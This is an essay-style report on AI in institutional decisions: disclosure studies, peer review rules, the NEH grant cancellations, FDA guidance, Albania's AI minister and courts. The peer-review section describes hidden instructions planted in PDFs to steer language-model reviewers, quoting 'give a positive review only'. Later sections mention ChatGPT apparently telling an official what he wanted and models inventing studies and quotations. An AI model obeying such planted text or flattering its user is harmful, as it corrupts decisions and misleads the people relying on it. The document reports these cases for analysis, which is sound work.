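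Most of the other studies concern news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews several in which readers rated headlines as less accurate or credible when they were labelled as AI-generated. In one, this happened even when the headline was true or a human had written it. Readers apparently took the label to mean that nobody had supervised the AI.

Prajod and colleagues then tested whether more detail would help. They recruited 40 people to read short articles that all involved AI. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. In the next two sessions, one group saw one sentence about the AI's role, while the other saw a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, said a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. The instructions told participants to read the disclosure, but six missed it in at least one session, and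 the researchers excluded them.

| | No disclosure | One sentence | Full paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles, out of 15 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Chose to see the source, per article | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The detailed disclosure reduced trust only in lifestyle articles. The overall drop in subscriptions was not quite statistically significant, but the drop for articles written largely by AI was significant. Even so, 22 of the 34 remaining participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred the one-sentence version wanted the option to open the details.

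Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the figures are rough. The paragraphs also described the AI's work differently from the single sentences. For lightly edited articles, the sentence mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph listed structuring, language and fact-checking, so readers may have reacted to hearing that AI had done more rather than to the amount of detail.

Disclosure can be useful even when it lowers trust. Readers who learned about the AI checked sources more often, which is sensible if AI makes undetected errors more likely, although many told the interviewers that they checked because the topic interested them. Disclosure also helps an applicant who learns that software scored her, becomes suspicious and finds a mistake in her credit file. It should lead people to trust a system about as much as it deserves, which is sometimes less than they do now.

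A notice that says only that an office uses AI doesn't help people tell a reliable office from an unreliable one. Suppose one benefits office wrongly refuses 2% of eligible applicants and another wrongly refuses 20%. If both announce only that they use AI, trust may fall equally in both, and applicants at the better office will worry needlessly. Independently checked error rates would give people a reason to trust one office more than the other. One of the studies that Prajod and colleagues review found that naming an article's sources reduced the loss of trust, which also suggests that people respond to evidence they can check.

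The loss of trust is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. If only honest institutions disclose that they use AI, they lose customers to rivals that use the same software and don't disclose it.

### Designing disclosure around the next step

Murray-Rust and colleagues propose that institutions plan transparency around what the recipient can do with it. They call a disclosure meaningful if the institution can produce it, it connects with people's own experience, and it supports action. The action could be correcting data, switching to another service, filing a complaint, damaging the institution's reputation or helping to redesign the system. What people can do with a disclosure depends on who receives it. For example, a freedom of information request is useful to an organised campaign group, but most individuals can do little with the process or the documents it produces.

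In one example, a welfare system tells an applicant that it found her ineligible because of two facts. She replies that one of them is wrong, and the system reevaluates her case. Another design, from a cited thesis, lets people choose a human official at the start, although the decision might take longer. A family that needs the money this month may not feel free to wait.

The new Australian duty does poorly by this standard. Organisations can produce the information, but they put it where few people look, and the law adds no right to act on it. The surveys also support the proposal in other ways. Australians ranked human review well above explanation, and many Dutch people who stayed silent did not know how to complain. But the low satisfaction among Australians who complained shows that a contact address is not enough, so somebody with the power to change the decision has to answer complaints.

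The experiments on reviewers reveal a gap in the proposal, because an explanation can be easy to produce, relevant to a clerk's work and easy to act on, yet still lead the clerk to approve a mistake. Institutions should therefore also measure whether a disclosure makes its recipients' actions more accurate. For clerks, this means counting the errors they catch separately from the correct outputs they overturn.

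Protection also shouldn't depend entirely on action by the person affected, since so few people act. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch regulator, wants the government to state in its decision letters whenever it has used an algorithm. According to Computable, he also wants judges to examine the algorithm's effect on a decision even if neither the citizen nor a lawyer asks. The letter would help people who are ready to appeal, and the judge's review would help those who appeal without realising that software was involved. People who never appeal would still depend on outside testers and regulators.

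### What laboratory tasks leave out

Estimating apartment prices for an hour in an experiment differs a lot from deciding loans for a year. Participants usually don't face angry applicants, quotas or managers who ask why they disagreed with the system. They also see errors fairly often, because researchers need enough of them to measure. A clerk whose system is right 98% of the time may stop checking, so experiments could overstate what share of errors real reviewers catch. They could also understate it, because an experienced clerk knows things about payslips that a participant recruited online doesn't.

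The trust experiments have a similar limitation, because a parent making a childcare claim can't avoid a tax office they distrust the way a reader can ignore a newspaper. Many of the experiments on explanations also predate the widespread use of language models, whose fluent explanations may be more persuasive than the charts and highlighted words in older studies.

An institution could get better evidence from its own staff by extending the Dutch regulator's planted-error test. It would randomly assign clerks to see different explanations and count how many planted errors each group catches over several months. It would have to remove the planted files before they affected anyone. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 390 planted errors in each group to detect a rise in the share caught from 40% to 50%, and more if some clerks are much better than others. A large bank or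 benefits agency could run a test of that size, but a small lender would have to pool its results with other institutions.

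## What decisions in science require

When a bank refuses a loan, the decision mostly concerns the bank and the applicant. When a journal accepts a paper, however, doctors and researchers who never saw the reviews may rely on its claims. If a funder turns down a project, the question it would have studied may go unanswered for years, and nobody can identify what it would have discovered.

Most journals already send rejected authors the reviews, which give them more explanation than a refused borrower gets. But reasons aren't enough in science, because other researchers have to be able to check a claim without trusting whoever approved it, usually by repeating the experiment or the calculation. If a laboratory used an AI model to get its result, other laboratories need the data, the model version and the settings, and they can't use a confidential file, even one that satisfies a court.

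Publication decisions are much harder to reproduce than experiments, even without AI. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. This inconsistency is unfair to individual authors, but it gives a good paper a second chance elsewhere. Suppose every journal wrongly rejects half of all good but unusual papers. If the journals judge independently, only about 6% of these papers are rejected by four journals in a row (0.5⁴). If all four journals rely on the same model and so make the same errors, up to 50% are. A shared model can also let more flawed papers through. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time will all miss it in 8 of 1,000 papers, but three reviewers who rely on the same model could all miss it in 200.

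Reviewers who consult the same model will tend to agree, and an editor may mistake their agreement for good evidence. Reviewers are usually anonymous so that they can criticise powerful colleagues. An author who suspects that a chatbot wrote a review therefore can't ask the reviewer about it, and only the editor is in a position to find out.

### Rules for reviewers

Most rules on AI in peer review began with concerns about confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a chatbot may be giving it to the chatbot's provider. *Science* barred reviewers from using AI to write their reviews in 2023. The *Nature* journals ask reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools, and to declare any AI help in the review itself.

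AI conferences have had to write more detailed rules because their reviewers use language models every day. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires its 2026 reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for any false content the model generates. It can also reject a reviewer's own submissions if the reviewer breaches confidentiality.

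The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set up two policies for reviewers' use of language models in 2026. Policy A forbids it. Policy B lets a reviewer give the paper to a model that won't train on it, such as one running on the reviewer's own computer. But Mao explains in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that the reviewer may not ask the model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or have it outline or write the review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers say which policy they prefer, authors may insist on Policy A, and the organisers match the two.

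Policy B tries to let reviewers use AI to understand a paper but not to judge it. The aim is sensible, but the finished review can look the same whether the reviewer asked the AI for a summary or for weaknesses. Only the chat history would show which.

Policy A is easier to enforce. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs, where language models would read them but people wouldn't see them. The instructions told a model to put certain phrases in its review. Using more than one phrase reduces false accusations. If an honest reviewer had a one-in-1,000 chance of writing a given phrase, checking 100,000 reviews for that phrase would produce about 100 false accusations. Checking for both of two unrelated phrases would produce one false accusation in every ten conferences of that size. Mao adds that a person confirmed each flagged case.

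ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 "reciprocal" reviewers, who review in return for having their own work considered, had broken rules they had explicitly accepted. The rejections therefore also penalized co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. The method catches only careless offenders, since rewriting the model's text in one's own words will probably remove the hidden phrases.

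Disclosure rules without such a check seem to be less effective. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, had analyzed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as written entirely by AI. Pangram has an interest in finding a lot of AI text, and its detector can be wrong, but even half that share would be high under a rule that makes reviewers responsible for every word.

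*AI's Latest Casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to the person who made it. The essay is right about accountability but probably overstates how traceable judgements used to be, because senior academics have long delegated reviews to their students, sometimes without telling the editor.

Hidden text can also be used against a conference. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found instructions such as "give a positive review only" concealed in 17 preprints from 14 institutions. A reviewer reading normally would not see these instructions, and a printed copy would not show them, so any record of an AI review has to include the exact file the model received.

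### Trials of AI in peer review

Two large conferences have openly tested AI reviewing. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of roughly 23,000 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendation to accept or reject. The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior academics who oversee them.

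*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents generally found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions about the research. Respondents also said the AI misread some equations and tables, wrote too much, and had difficulty judging which problems were important. The last weakness is the most serious for a decision, because nearly every paper has faults and the editor has to know which ones undermine the result. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, paid for the computing through credits.

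A survey measures what people thought of the reviews, and readers can prefer a review that is wrong. In the experiments on over-reliance, explanations similarly led people to accept bad advice.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (2025) describes a more modest trial with a stronger design, run by ICLR, which received 11,603 submissions for 2025. Software suggested improvements to over 20,000 randomly chosen human reviews, for instance where a comment was vague, rude or based on a misunderstanding of the paper. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the suggestions, which played no part in the decision on the paper. The reviewer could ignore them.

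About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Because reviews were chosen at random to receive suggestions, they can be compared with reviews that didn't receive them. However, neither trial shows that a conference accepted better papers. Testing this would require an independent judgement of which papers were right, perhaps years later.

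ICML may soon provide a further comparison. It assigns some reviewers to Policy A or B at random, partly to measure whether the two policies lead to different outcomes. ICML's *LLM Policy* says the organisers will compensate for systematic differences they find. They have said only that they might publish the analysis, but authors whose papers were part of the experiment have a good claim to see it.

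### Research funding

Public funders have mostly restricted their reviewers' use of AI. Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. In December 2023, the National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it hasn't approved. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, adopted a similar ban for assessors in 2024.

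These rules are based on the assumption that the danger comes from reviewers using chatbots. But in the best-documented American case, officials used a chatbot after the reviewers had finished and the agency had awarded the money.

#### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, funds research and public projects in history, literature and similar subjects. Outside experts assess each application, an advisory council considers it, and the chair makes the final decision. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants at once. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) reconstructed how the cancellations happened in an opinion of 7 May 2026.

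Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump had created, ran the review. NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. For each grant that the staff had not connected to DEI, one of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short project description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters.

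Fox didn't define DEI, and testified that he had no idea how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the applications. ChatGPT flagged a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses because it would offer insight into Jewish thought. It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation described the industry's lobbying and ended in "#DEI".

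The judge, Colleen McMahon, suspected that ChatGPT was giving the answers it inferred Fox wanted. That is plausible, but the question's wording is enough to explain many of the results. Almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity, so a yes could be an accurate answer to a badly chosen question. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a precise definition and a neutrally worded question, then counting how many answers changed.

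Fox added the answers to the lists of grants to cancel, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and sent the lists to the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. He didn't tell McDonald where the rationales came from. On 1 April McDonald asked DOGE to spare every project whose rationale showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald was later shown some of the rationales and testified that one mischaracterised the grant and that others contained no reason to cancel.

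His request suggests that the rationales weren't the real reason for many cancellations. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden, so around 97% were cancelled. A grant could evidently lose its funding whatever ChatGPT answered. An auditor who read only the "DEI Rationale" column would have found a reason beside each grant and might have assumed it explained the decision.

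Grantees received a form letter. It claimed that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and materially failed to comply with the grant agreement, and that the agency was redirecting money to support the president's agenda. No finding about the individual grantee supported the claim of non-compliance. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, offered no way to appeal, and asked recipients to write only with urgent questions. DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent the letters from addresses outside the agency.

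If the letter had included the rationale, the historian of plastics could have refuted it in one sentence. The refutation might have made no difference, since DOGE had just ignored the same objection from the head of the agency. A public register would not have helped in time, because only about three weeks passed between DOGE's first meeting with NEH leaders and the letters.

The records mattered more. When the grantees sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None showed how anyone had selected the grants, and none mentioned AI. The judge ordered a proper search, and the government produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers. The government already had this evidence, so a rule that only required the agency to keep records would not have helped the grantees without a judge willing to doubt that the first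 27 documents were complete.

McMahon ruled for the grantees. According to the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, she found that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The use of AI was no defence. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a summary by the law firm Feldesman, quotes her description of ChatGPT as the government's "chosen instrument". Even if Fox had used a well-tested model with a careful definition and logged every step, the main faults would have remained, because DOGE would still have lacked the authority to cancel the grants and the government would still have been punishing people for their views.

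The judge permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, and the agency has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, told its members that the government appealed on 6 July 2026 but has to comply in the meantime. The appeal is before the Second Circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

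In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case about the cancellation of NEH and NSF grants to University of California researchers. Officials had selected the grants by searching for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that this leaves in place a ruling that the cancellations probably violated the First Amendment. The refusal sets no precedent for the Second Circuit, but it denies the government the support it had hoped for.

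### AI evidence for new drugs

Drug regulators also decide what counts as knowledge, since an approval rests on a finding that a medicine is safe and works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed proposal for judging evidence that comes from an AI model. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes assessing whether a model's output is credible for a stated "context of use", rather than whether the model is good in general. The context of use covers the model's particular job and how much other evidence the decision rests on.

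The draft illustrates this with an invented drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company wants a model to identify which trial participants can safely go home after a dose.

| Step | What the company does | In the FDA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines the question | Which participants are at low risk and need no hospital monitoring? |
| 2 | Defines the context of use | The model alone sorts participants by risk |
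| 3 | Assesses the model risk | High: nothing else checks the model, and a mistake could kill someone |
| 4 | Plans how to establish credibility | Describes the model and its data, and chooses tests strict enough for a high risk |
| 5 | Carries out the plan | Runs the tests on data the model hasn't seen |
| 6 | Documents the results | Reports them, with any departures from the plan |
| 7 | Decides whether the model is adequate | Uses it, or changes the model or its job |

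Model risk in step 3 combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. A company whose model fails at step 7 can therefore lower this risk by reducing the model's influence, for example by having a doctor examine every participant as well.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants will have a dangerous reaction. A model that classifies everyone as low-risk is right 98% of the time but misses all 20, who are then sent home. For this use, the company has to report how many of the 20 the model identifies. The same accuracy might be acceptable for a model that sorts documents.

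The proposal covers laboratory studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that it leaves out drug discovery. That is reasonable because trials should still expose the mistake if a model suggests a useless molecule, even though the mistake wastes money.

The framework is not in force. In March 2026 the FDA's website still labelled it a draft, with non-binding recommendations and the words "Not for implementation". Even a final version would give the evidence mainly to the regulator. Companies would agree with the FDA on whether and when to submit the credibility report, and much of its content could be a trade secret. The FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of approved drugs with confidential parts removed, so outside scientists can follow the argument but may not be able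 to re-run the model.

The FDA reveals less about its own AI. In June 2025 it announced Elsa, a language model that helps staff summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and choose factories to inspect. It said Elsa does not learn from data that companies submit. The next month CNN reported that some employees had seen it invent studies. The FDA's parent department also lists the agency's AI systems in a public inventory each year. A company can't learn from any of this whether a reviewer relied on Elsa's summary of its trial.

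The FDA could apply its own seven steps to Elsa. Elsa has little influence on a decision if the reviewer reads the original reports of side effects, but much more if she reads only Elsa's summary, since the omission of a single death could then change the decision.

### What the record should contain

A journal, funder or drug regulator needs to record everything the bank records about a decision, and more. The table shows what a journal might add for a hypothetical paper about a blood test.

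| Extra field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and its limits | The test detects the disease two years before symptoms, in people over 50 |
| Materials for repeating the work | Data and code in a public archive; version 2.1 of the software that read the samples |
| Reviewers | Three, with their specialities; names known only to the editor |
| AI use by each reviewer | Reviewer 1 used none. Reviewers 2 and 3 asked the same language model for weaknesses; prompts and answers attached |
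| File the model read | Exact copy, checked for hidden text |
| Disagreement | Reviewer 1 thought the comparison group too small. The other two didn't mention it, and the editor accepted the paper |
| Later events | Another laboratory failed to repeat the result 14 months later |

The editor believed that two of the three reviewers were satisfied. Judging from the record, reviewers 2 and 3 seem to have provided something closer to one opinion than two, so the editor should probably have looked for another reviewer before overruling the first. The editor could not have learned this from the two reviews alone, even if both were honest and well written.

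Everyone should see the claim, the materials, the later events and a statement of how the journal used AI. The authors should also see the AI's comments on their paper, labelled as AI-generated, as authors did at AAAI. Reviewers' names can stay confidential unless a misconduct inquiry needs them, so anonymity is no reason to keep the AI's role secret.

A funder's record also needs a definition of each criterion, written before anyone applies it. At the NEH, that definition and the authority field already in the bank's record would have exposed the problem. A drug regulator would add the context of use and the tests the model passed for that use.

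Journals and funders would also have to share some of this information, because none of them alone can see a model's error repeating across a field. Each could publish which models it uses, in which versions and for which tasks. If someone then discovered that one version of a popular reviewing model overlooks small comparison groups, every journal that had used that version could find the papers accepted with its help and ask a person to review them again.

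## What decisions by governments and courts require

Nobody can choose a different tax office or criminal court, whereas an author can send a rejected paper to another journal. Governments also act in the name of all their citizens, including those a decision does not affect. When a government lets software decide, citizens can therefore ask both whether the result was correct and who gave the government the right to decide that way.

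### Why public power needs a stricter justification

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about people who govern others: what they use their power for, how they use it, and whether they are entitled to it. Good results are enough to settle only the first. People ruled by a wise and kind dictator still have a reason to remove him, because they never authorised him and can't hold him to any rules.

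In one of Lazar's examples, a town secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables, notifies them and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town may have appointed him, but he can't show it, so you have no more reason to obey him than to obey any other passer-by. Lazar concludes that authority partly depends on people being able to verify it. Any reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether officials followed the rules and had the right to decide, so officials must be able to explain their decisions.

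On this view, officials owe explanations to the person affected, but mainly to the political community. Vredenburgh's argument is instead based on the affected person's interests. The state doesn't have to explain every decision unprompted, but it must be able to explain any decision when asked. It should be able to show which rules the software applied, whether the data were appropriate evidence, and whether a trivial change in the inputs would have reversed the result. It also needs an audit trail that traces the decision through each official or contractor back to the voters. None of this requires citizens to understand the mathematics inside a model.

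Lazar also answers London's argument that proven accuracy can replace explanation. Trials can show that a treatment works, but if a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can find out whether he would have committed a crime if released. Lazar responds to the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that an institution can explain an official's decision through the procedure, the evidence and the official's authority, without knowing what she was thinking.

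Few citizens will follow an audit trail themselves, so meeting the transparency standard depends on whether courts, journalists and members of parliament can get the records.

### The duty to give reasons in Europe

The EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights require EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and most European countries have a similar duty in national law. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) traces the duty to the citizen's need to challenge decisions in court. The duty also makes officials check the facts against the law before they decide.

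Reasons can be short. In 2012 the CJEU accepted little more than a sentence as the stated reasons for freezing an Ivorian newspaper publisher's assets, because it identified her position and what she was accused of. But an institution normally has to give its reasons with the decision, and if it gave none, it usually can't fix this by explaining itself once the case reaches court.

Olsen and colleagues illustrate the duty to explain decisions with a Danish law that compensates parents who lose earnings while caring for a seriously ill child at home. If a municipality refuses compensation, it has to name the child's illness and explain why it doesn't meet the statute's definition. This is a legal explanation. The law has never required officials to give a causal explanation of what happened in their brains, so Olsen and colleagues oppose requiring one of what happened in a model's weights.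 They propose an "administrative Turing test", under which an authority may use AI-supported decisions only if a caseworker can't immediately tell them from human ones.

The test made more sense in 2019 than it does now. A language model can write a convincing refusal on almost any ground, so passing the test wouldn't show that the stated reasons were the actual reasons for the decision, or that they matched the child's medical file.

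Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, go further, calling for legislation that defines in some detail what a system may do and for each decision to state the information and data behind it. Otherwise, they argue, the discretion of the official who gives final approval may be an illusion, since she can rarely search every database by hand and wouldn't have time if she could. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* similarly describes the EU duty as a useful starting point that leaves several aspects of AI-informed decisions unclear.

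In a 2022 case about screening air passengers, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out self-learning systems, partly because it might be impossible to discover why a program had flagged someone. The passenger would then have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

### Chenery and reasons that come too late

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from a dispute about a utility company whose managers, including members of the Chenery family, bought its shares during its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties when it refused to let those shares count equally with other investors' shares in the new company.

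In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers argued that its expertise justified the same result, but the Court would not consider a reason the Commission had not relied on in its decision, and sent the case back. The Commission refused again, this time citing its own experience and the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld the decision.

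The purpose of the Chenery rule is to keep the decision with the agency that Congress chose, though the rule can look like a formality because the Chenerys won the first case and ended up no better off. A judge or government lawyer who supplies a better reason makes a judgement that belongs to the agency, and so would a language model that did the same.

Suppose a model scores the Danish parent's application and the municipality refuses it, and that an American federal agency runs an identical scheme. The table compares how the reasons for refusal might come about in each case.

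| Origin of the reasons | European duty | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes them after the parent appeals | Too late in most cases | The court disregards them |
| A language model writes them after the score but before the letter, and an official signs without reading the file | On time, but they may not be the reasons for the refusal | On time, but a court can reject them if the record shows they are a pretext |
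| An official reads the file, reaches her own conclusion and has a model tidy the wording | Acceptable if the grounds are sound | Acceptable if the grounds are sound |

The middle case is the difficult one because its letter looks the same as the letter in the last case. American courts sometimes reject false reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question in the census because it concluded from the record that the government's stated reason was contrived. But judges usually presume that officials acted properly and rarely allow questions about their thinking. An agency might also withhold its prompts as internal deliberation. To prove that the score came first, the parent would need records of when each step happened and what text the model received. The rules that limit questioning and protect deliberation both developed long before anyone had to ask for such records.

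### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to Diella, an AI system that began as a chatbot on the government's website. He promised it would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". The post is symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18, according to TechBriefly's *Albania appoints Diella AI minister for public procurement* (2025). Analysts thought the president's mandate gave Rama the authority for Diella's "creation and functioning", according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. If so, Rama kept the legal power.

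Rama has also said that the government is delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled fraud, and suggested the programmer, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). The government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in Uruguay's El País. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

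There may be few decisions to explain so far. A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications. The Media and Information Agency's undated government notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, describes the use of AI in procurement as a target for the following autumn.

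The public knows that Diella uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and which state agency runs it. The Express Tribune reported that the government gave no details at the launch about human oversight or safeguards against manipulation. Prosecutors have since accused the agency's managers of rigging tenders for a criminal group. There is no sign that anyone used Diella for this, but the accusation shows why an AI system's having no relatives to favor is a weak guarantee against corruption, since the people who write its rules may have relatives they want to favor.

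By November 2026 Rama had announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That would be an improvement, because a construction company could see, for example, that the software had misread its tax certificate. The company would still need to know which official had accepted the result and could reverse it. If procurement officials continue to sign the awards, Diella is an adviser despite its title, and responsibility is already established by law. If they don't, even a complete record of Diella's calculations won't establish who is responsible.

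*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and companies. Calling them actors describes their influence and doesn't imply that they are persons. The paper is right that rules on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review remain tied to human officials. In Albania, however, calling the software a minister has mostly made it harder to see which human to hold responsible.

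### Choosing and drafting American regulations

A US federal agency that wants to make or repeal a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its final choice. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not adequately explained its decision.

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that DOGE, the unit behind the cancelled humanities grants, had built an AI tool to find regulations that no statute required. The goal was to eliminate half of about 200,000 regulations. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. One official checking them all in ten eight-hour days would have had less than four and a half minutes per section. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread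 the law in places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the transport department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel had told staff that rules only needed to be "good enough".

Using a model for drafting is easier to defend. Agency heads have long signed text that their staff wrote, and Chenery doesn't prevent them from adopting a model's text if they understand and accept its reasons. But the model may supply the reasons along with the wording, and a busy official may adopt an argument nobody at the agency has examined.

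When an agency uses an AI tool to select rules for repeal, the tool affects the decision itself. If the tool's output wrongly states that no statute requires a safety rule, and the agency repeals the rule for that reason, a court can correct the error of law. If officials instead repeal the rule because of the output but write a new justification, the stated reason may be a pretext, but outsiders will struggle to prove it.

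The public learned about both projects from journalists with access to internal documents and staff. Someone who comments on a proposed repeal can dispute its published reasons, but to dispute why the regulation was selected, they would need the tool's instructions, its assessment of that regulation, and any changes an official made. An agency could easily publish these with the proposal, since the software has already produced most of them.

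### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court received a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment system. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

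Loomis could see his scores and the answers and public records that went into them. Neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighted this information, because the company treated the weighting as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, since he could not test whether the scores were accurate.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal against the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the facts underlying the score, and that the score was only one of several considerations. Under the ruling, judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and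 that studies have raised concerns about how they treat minorities.

Judges learn from the warnings that they should be careful with the scores, but not how. A judge who reads that a score may overstate the risk for minority defendants still doesn't know whether it does so for the man in front of her, or by how much. She might ignore the score entirely, but then there is no reason to include it in the report.

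The trial judge in State v. Loomis later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS risk assessment. That may be true, but he said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can test it by repeating the decision without the assessment. If an agency had made the decision, the Chenery rule would have allowed a court to uphold it only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule doesn't apply to lower courts, whose judgments an appeal court may uphold for a different legal reason. This is defensible on questions of law, which the appeal court has the authority to answer itself. It is harder to defend when the question is what influenced a judge's choice of sentence.

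### Judges who use language models

The Loomis court at least knew that software had played a part. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors. When lawyers in Wingate's case asked for an explanation, he blamed clerical mistakes. In October, after a senator's inquiry, both judges acknowledged that staff had used generative AI for the drafts. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity.

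Interim guidance for the federal courts from July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial work to AI and suggests that users consider whether to disclose their use of it. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. It makes judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, but says they generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

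That position has a good precedent, because judges don't tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk drafted. It works if the judge checks everything. When she doesn't, as in the American cases, the parties are the people most likely to notice a false quotation, and they would look harder if they knew a model had helped. Disclosure seems most important when a model has summarised evidence or suggested an outcome, and hardly necessary when it has only corrected the grammar.

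In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling on an autistic boy's medical costs in which the judge had printed his questions to ChatGPT and its answers. The court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. ChatGPT's answers were an explanation generated afterward, and the decision did not depend on them. The court could establish this only because the judge had disclosed what he did. It stressed that AI may not replace a judge, and that judges who use it must be open about it and check its output.

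### Whether better records can make up for missing authority

A government could keep fuller records of a model's decisions than of an official's, and it could re-run the model. If the Wisconsin judge had been a model, an auditor could have re-run it without the COMPAS score to see whether the sentence changed. Olsen and colleagues also think AI could produce better explanations by showing how facts and legal arguments relate across many cases. On this evidence, a well-documented system could be easier to inspect than most offices are today.

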